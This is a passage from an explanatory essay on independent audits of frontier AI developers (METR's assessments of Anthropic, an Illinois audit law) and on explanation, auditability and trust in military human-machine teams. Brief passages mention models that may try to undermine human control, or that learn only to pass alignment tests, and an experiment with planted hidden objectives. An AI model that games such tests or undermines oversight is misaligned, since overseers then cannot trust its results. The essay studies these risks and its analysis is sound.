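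The investigation also showed that the August report was more confident than the company's private version. According to the public version, AI had sped up the company's work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described the true figure as more likely to be lower than higher, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

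The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic uses an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Readers who had only the public report could not have known how close the estimate was.

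METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents the evaluators' main conclusions without most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic redacted that evidence, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It still acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

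There are some reasons to accept that judgement. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, and twice within the year it criticised the company that had given it access. An evaluator's favourable findings are more credible if it also publishes unfavourable ones. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. But the company still decides whom to invite, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be careful about criticising it.

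Someone with legal authority to see the evidence could reduce this dependence on a single evaluator. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic and look at the full report. ("RSI" means recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.) If a second team examined the same evidence and reached the same conclusion, readers would have more reason to believe it, even if the evidence stayed secret.

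### Which standard to audit against

Access and independence are of limited use if nobody knows what a safe result would look like. The auditor of the detection aid could agree a maximum miss rate with the army before testing began. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that no comparable standard exists for the risk that people lose control of advanced AI. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may have taught their models only to do well on those tests. Cotra therefore thinks talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature, and that companies should publish more of their evidence so researchers can develop standards.

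An Illinois law signed on July 6, 2026 requires the largest developers of advanced AI to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that developers must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents they publish. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

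The law is weaker on standards. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that the audits check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks, so passing would mean something different for each company. A company that promised very little could pass every year, while one that promised to test every model for a particular danger could fail for skipping one. The audits are still useful because they can catch broken promises, and outsiders can criticise a weak framework because the frameworks are public.

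Readers will also see only a small part of the auditor's report. According to Crowell & Moring, companies must publish a "high-level summary" of it. Readers may learn less from these summaries than from METR's heavily redacted assessment unless the summaries list what the auditor could not examine and which findings rest on unpublished evidence.

### Explanations and audits depend on each other

An operator cannot test whether an explanation is faithful while an alert is on her screen. She would have to erase parts of the image, run the aid again and compare the scores, and that would check only one case. An auditor can run this test on hundreds of alerts. Suppose she removes the cue that the explanation ranked highest in each of 100 alerts, and the score hardly changes in 30 of them. The army would then know that crews should not use those explanations to accept or reject alerts until the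 developer had fixed them. The auditor should report results for day and dusk separately here too, since an explanation tool may work well in one and badly in the other.

Auditors depend on explanation tools in turn. A miss rate can show that the aid fails at dusk, but not why, and a developer who doesn't know the cause may fix the wrong thing. Some faults may not affect the test results. If every test image carries the same date stamp as the training images, an aid that relies on the stamp will pass, then fail in the field. Tracing which parts of the image affect the score could expose this reliance before anyone depends on the aid.

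Durán and Jongsma's objection applies here too, because an auditor who uses an interpretability tool has to trust the tool. The hidden-objective experiment suggests a way to earn that trust. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues knew what was wrong with their model, so they could tell which teams had found it. An army could have someone plant a fault in a copy of the detection aid and see whether its auditors and their tools find it.

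The discovery rate would show how far to trust a clean report. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the real aid has a serious hidden fault, and that auditors never report a fault that isn't there. If they find three-quarters of planted faults, a clean report lowers the chance to about 6 percent (0.05 out of 0.85). If they find only a quarter, it lowers the chance to about 16 percent (0.15 out of 0.95). Both figures are probably too low, because people who plant faults tend to choose ones they can describe, and real faults may be harder to find.

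## What happens in human-machine teams before, during and after an error

Auditors will miss some faults, so people who work with an AI system have to be ready for its mistakes. Konaev and colleagues asked whether explainability or auditability does more to build, maintain and adjust trust in human-machine teams, and the answer may differ at each stage. An operator forms her first expectations of the system in training, then has to decide, often under pressure, when to depend on it, and revises her opinion after seeing it fail.

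### Before use

New users often expect too much. Konaev and colleagues describe research in which people began with high trust in software agents, but after an error rated them as less reliable than they actually were. Trust fell especially quickly when the errors came early.

Accurate expectations can soften this reaction. In the audit, the detection aid missed 4 percent of objects by day and 12 percent at dusk. In a training exercise with ten hidden vehicles, it would have a 34 percent chance of missing at least one by day (1 − 0.96^10) and a 72 percent chance at dusk (1 − 0.88^10). Soldiers who expected a nearly perfect aid would probably be disappointed on their first evening, while those who knew the figures could treat one miss at dusk as normal and several misses at noon as a sign that something had changed.

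Sanneman (2020), in *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots*, suggests that robots give people this kind of information themselves. A factory robot might tell a new teammate that it can lift parts of up to 10 kilograms, that it cannot sense whether someone is in its workspace, and that it puts 90 percent of items in the right place. Sanneman calls these statements explanations, but none of them gives the reason for a particular action. The lifting limit comes from the design documents and the 90 percent from tests, so the robot would be passing on the results of an inspection. In another example, a vehicle is trained mostly on highways, and anyone who examined its training data could warn drivers about city streets before it failed on one.

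Figures like these cannot settle an individual case. Cancro, Pan and Foulds point out in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (2022) that the case may be unlike anything in the tests. Knowing a system's limits is also useful only if somebody can do better than the system beyond them. The National Academies' *Trusting AI Teammates* (2022) cites an analysis in which calibrating trust made no difference when the person and the machine tended to fail in the same cases. If a soldier cannot see vehicles at dusk, she gains little from knowing that the aid misses them too, unless she can call on someone with better equipment.

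Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, recommend training military operators in what a system can and cannot do, introducing it gradually, and monitoring the operators as well as the system. They also want operators to learn about their own habits, because people take more risks when they feel protected. For example, drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and followed other cars more closely. A reassuring audit might also lead operators to take more risks.

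Their main cautionary example is the Boeing 737 Max, which crashed twice after a faulty sensor reading led its flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. The software was not AI, but it had passed certification. Christianson and colleagues blame Boeing for trusting the software too much and the regulator for trusting Boeing's certification of it. Pilots and passengers who relied on the certificate therefore trusted the software too much as well. Inspection is the main source of good expectations before use, but a poor inspection can give everyone who relies on a fleet the same bad expectations.

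Training has a similar weakness. Konaev and colleagues cite evidence that it can make people less complacent by teaching them how reliable a system is, but can also make them rely on the system too much once it becomes familiar. A crew that practises only on scenes where the aid succeeds will learn to trust it too much, even if the manual gives accurate figures for its reliability.

### Three levels of information during use

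During a mission, an operator needs to know what the system is doing. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) divided this information into three levels. They adapted the levels from research on situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The examples in the table come from later experiments with a simulated robotic mule that carried supplies for an infantry squad.

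| Level | What the operator learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system's current state, goal and plan | The mule is returning to base |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints on it | Saving time is its priority |
| 3 | The likely outcome, the chance of success and the uncertainty | It will use extra fuel on the way |

Only level 2 is explanation in the narrow sense of giving reasons. The levels do not depend on each other, and Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator with little time may need only the first and third. They also do not expect trust to rise with transparency, since learning more about an unreliable system should make people trust it less.

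Reasons are most useful when the operator can act on them. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of experiments based on the model, gives the example of an agent whose plan accounts for three constraints. An operator who knows from an intelligence report that one of them no longer matters can tell the agent to ignore it. If she saw only the plan, she might not realise that a better one was possible. The National Academies committee calls this ability to influence a teammate "directability" and argues that transparency should come with it.

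### The robotic mule

*Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017) tested the model with 60 people, who watched for threats in a virtual environment while keeping track of the mule. Each person used four displays, in varying order. The first showed level 1 information, such as the mule's surroundings, supplies and goal. The second added the main reason for its actions, and the third added predictions, such as its arrival time and use of resources. The fourth also showed how uncertain the information was.

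People understood the mule's reasoning better with the third display than with the second, and were better at predicting what would happen to it. They also trusted the mule most with the third display. The choice of display accounted for about 10 percent of the variation in trust (η² = 0.097). Trust was slightly but not significantly lower with the fourth display, which added uncertainty information, than with the third. The extra information did not noticeably increase workload.

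Predictions improved people's understanding of the reasons, perhaps because a priority such as "save time" means little until people can see how much time a plan would save and how much fuel it would use.

Higher trust in the mule does not show that the displays made trust more accurate. Most earlier research on these teams used agents that never made mistakes, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019). When a robot is flawless, any increase in trust makes that trust more accurate, so a study cannot distinguish a display that helps people judge the robot from one that only makes them trust it more.

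### When the advice can be wrong

Mercado and colleagues ran a more demanding test in 2016, with college students and an agent that was sometimes wrong. The agent proposed plans for using unmanned vehicles to defend a base, and the students decided which to carry out. The National Academies' *AI Transparency and Explainability* (2022) reports that adding the agent's reasons increased acceptance of good advice by 11 percent and rejection of bad advice by 12 percent. Adding its predictions and uncertainty as well increased acceptance by a further 2 percent and rejection by a further 14 percent. The students also reported more trust and did not take longer to respond.

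This is better evidence for explanation than the mule experiment, because students rejected more bad plans without rejecting more good ones. It also contrasts with the experiments on incomes and beer reviews, where explanations added little. Fok's idea of verifiability may explain the difference, because a plan has requirements that people can compare with the agent's reasons and predictions.

When Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with uncertainty as a separate step, people again performed best with the most information, but this time they took longer. Uncertainty information therefore helped people who had to choose a plan, although it had not helped people who only had to monitor a mule. The delay might be acceptable in a planning room but too long during an attack.

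More information can also make decisions worse. RoboLeader, another simulated agent, recommended route changes to people guiding a convoy of robotic vehicles. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes two experiments with three versions of RoboLeader's messages. The first gave only the recommendation, the second added a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and the third added both the reason and the age of the report, such as one hour.

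In the first experiment, people's only information about the alternative route came from RoboLeader. Giving the reason made them less complacent and improved their choices. Adding the age of the report cancelled this benefit, perhaps because people could not tell whether fog reported an hour earlier would still be there. They reported more trust in the two versions that led to worse choices, so a developer who relied on trust ratings would have rejected the display that led to the best ones. In the second experiment, people had information about both routes, and the reasons harmed those prone to complacency more than they helped anyone else.

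The value of an explanation also depends on how capable the robot is. *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) studied people who worked with a robot on simulated reconnaissance missions. The robot could explain its assessments, for instance by stating that it was 67 percent confident. Trust was measured by people's own ratings and by how often their decisions matched the robot's advice. According to Konaev and colleagues, explanations made no significant difference to trust when the robot was highly capable. The National Academies committee cites the same experiment as evidence that explanations improve trust, so the improvement apparently came with the less capable robot.

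People working with a reliable robot can see that it succeeds, and participants in Ahn and colleagues' experiments responded more clearly to outcomes than to reasons. Explanations can add more when results are mixed. But ratings and agreement rates cannot show whether people followed the less able robot's good advice more than its bad advice. A stated confidence of 67 percent could help people tell good advice from bad, provided the robot is right about two-thirds of the time when it gives that figure.

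A teammate's explanations can also be a distraction. Participants in Hauptman and colleagues' experiment trusted an AI more when it explained less. Each participant worked with one AI teammate to set up a small computer network in a simulator, powering the devices and moving the cables while the AI configured the software. Because they had a separate job to do, participants may have had little use for the AI's reasons. In follow-up sessions, 12 participants helped the researchers work out which explanations a team needs and when. Hauptman and colleagues also describe a study in the video game Minecraft, where explanations improved the performance of novices but not of more experienced players. Showing the AI's full decision tree overloaded even the novices.

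### Pressure and automation bias

High workload makes people more likely to follow a machine without checking it. This tendency, called automation bias, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not raise an alert. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's advice even though it is wrong.

Konaev and colleagues describe a flight simulator experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) with 25 pilots. The pilots missed 55 percent of the automation's failures, such as entering the wrong altitude clearance. When an automated alert falsely warned of an engine fire, all 25 shut the engine down, although the engine's other readings were normal.

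The second result is less alarming than it sounds, because the simulator represented a Boeing 747, which has four engines and can fly without one of them. If ignoring a real fire is 100 times as bad as shutting down a healthy engine, a pilot should shut the engine down whenever the chance of a fire exceeds about 1 percent. Even a sceptical pilot might therefore have shut it down. Konaev and colleagues acknowledge that a single-engine aircraft would have made a better test, but they still see the result as evidence of automation bias because no pilot acted on the normal readings.

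The missed failures, like the detection aid's missed vehicles, set off no alert, so there was no alert to explain. An inspection could have helped by identifying the entries the automation most often gets wrong, so that pilots knew what to check. An explanation of the false alarm might have shown that only one sensor indicated a fire. But the pilots already had contrary evidence on their instruments, so giving people evidence does not ensure that they use it in an emergency.

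More experienced pilots were less likely to notice the failures. Konaev and colleagues attribute this to dependence that builds when a system has proved reliable. A long record of success is a good reason to trust automation, but it can lead people to stop checking whether that trust is still justified.

Researchers disagree about how much information an operator should get in such moments. The National Academies committee describes one group that wants more live information, because a system that keeps learning will soon differ from the one its operators trained on. Another group expects operators to be too busy to read it and would provide it in briefings before a mission and reviews afterwards. For urgent decisions, the experiments support a compromise in which operators see the system's current state and the likely result of acting, and get longer explanations in the review.

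### After an error

The third mule study, Wright, Chen and Lakhmani's *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction* (2020), tested whether knowing a robot's reasoning protects trust when the robot makes mistakes. Participants watched simulated squads cross a training course and looked out for targets. The soldiers always responded correctly to events, but the mule sometimes misread them and did the wrong thing. It always gave basic information about its actions and their expected outcome, and in some trials it also explained its reasoning.

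The extra reasoning did not offset the damage from errors. People who saw an error trusted the mule less, expected it to be less reliable in future, and became less confident in their own judgement of it. They also rated it as less likable, less intelligent and less safe. Their ratings of its reliability recovered slowly if it made no more mistakes. More transparency did increase trust when the mule was collecting or filtering information, which the Army Research Laboratory takes as a hint that detailed reasoning helps with some tasks. The mule always gave some explanation, so the experiment does not show what happens without any.

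A lasting loss of trust is not necessarily an overreaction. A simple way to estimate reliability from a short record is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which keeps the estimate away from 0 and 100 percent:

estimated reliability = (successes + 1) / (tasks + 2)

After ten successes in ten tasks, the estimate is 11/12, or 92 percent. With one failure among the ten, it is 10/12, or 83 percent. Ten more successes then raise it to 20/22, or 91 percent, but an observer who had seen 20 successes and no failures would estimate 95 percent. So a sensible person's trust would fall after an error, recover slowly and stay a little lower, much like the ratings of the mule. The same arithmetic can help compare ways a team might repair trust.

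Explanations can repair trust if they show that the error has a narrow cause. Konaev and colleagues cite advice that a system should report why it failed, how the failure affects the mission and how to limit the damage, though in combat the report may have to wait until it will not distract anyone. An explanation can also show that there was no error. The National Academies committee notes that people may distrust an AI system because it acts on information they do not have. A mule that turns back for no apparent reason may have detected an obstacle the squad cannot see.

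An apology does not explain the cause of an error, so it should not change people's estimate of the system's reliability, though it might be useful evidence that the system has detected the error. A promise to do better justifies trust only if someone fixes the fault. The National Academies committee cites a study in which promises to repair errors changed how a robot's explanations affected trust. If such promises restore trust even when the fault remains, they could lead people to trust a robot that will fail again.

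Records could provide the missing check. An audit log might show that one sensor caused the failure, and later tests might show that a new sensor fixed it. The failure would then no longer count against the system, leaving nine successes in nine tasks and an estimate of 10/11, or 91 percent. The record would immediately restore as much trust as ten more successful tasks. Records could also reduce trust, by showing that a fault remained or that it affected every robot of that type.

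Konaev and colleagues suggest that auditability may help restore trust after an accident by providing "a track record of what happened", but they cite no experiment that tested this. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, listed low auditability among the barriers to trust in 2016, but this does not show that better auditability would repair trust. The third mule study offers only indirect support. People's ratings rose as they watched the robot succeed again, so they did respond to a record. However, they saw that record for themselves, whereas with an audit they would have to believe an investigator.

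Average trust after a failure can also be misleading. The National Academies committee describes studies in which highly reliable automation failed and people split into a high-trust group and a low-trust group. A reassuring report might help the low-trust group but make the high-trust group more complacent.

### The Patriot shootdown

On 2 April 2003, two US Navy F/A-18s that had completed a mission over Baghdad approached an area of central Iraq where the Army had placed Patriot missile batteries. The Patriot system wrongly classified the leading aircraft as a ballistic missile and raised an alert. The tactical director at battalion command then ordered the launchers to "ready". The system was in automatic mode and fired, killing the aircraft's pilot.

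An explanation at the console might have listed the flight features that led to the classification, and an experienced operator might have noticed that they did not fit a ballistic missile. But Patriot operators were fairly junior and poorly trained for that judgement, and the explanation would have had to reach the director before the order. A warning that readying the launchers would cause the system to fire might have been more useful, especially if the director meant only to prepare them. In Chen and colleagues' model, that warning combines the system's current state (level 1) with the likely outcome (level 3) and includes no reasoning.

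An inspection before the war could have corrected crews' beliefs about the system's reliability by showing how often it mistook aircraft for missiles. In an invented example, 1,000 friendly flights and two enemy missiles pass a battery. If the system detected both missiles but misclassified 0.5 percent of the aircraft as missiles, five of its seven missile alerts would be false. A crew told only that the system classified 99.5 percent of aircraft correctly might believe nearly every alert. Konaev and colleagues quote John Hawley of the Army Research Laboratory, who wrote that the crews did what they were trained to do, and that widespread beliefs about the system's reliability were "not generally accurate".

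However, knowing the error rate would not have shown whether this alert was false. The crews feared chemical attacks on advancing troops, so they could not ignore alerts that were probably wrong. The inspection would have had to lead to a change in procedure, such as a second check before anyone readied the launchers. That check would have given the crew time to use an explanation if they had one.

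The later investigations partly blamed "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation", a cause that no console display would have shown. Konaev and colleagues trace that trust to the stress of the mission and the culture of air defence, as well as to the operators' inexperience and training. The kind of records that the Pentagon's later "traceable" principle calls for would help investigators distinguish a fault in the classification software from a fault in how people used it.

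A good investigation should have lowered the crews' trust in the system's ability to recognise friendly aircraft, not restored their earlier trust, which had contributed to the accident. It need not have lowered their trust in the system's ability to hit a real missile, a separate function with its own record.
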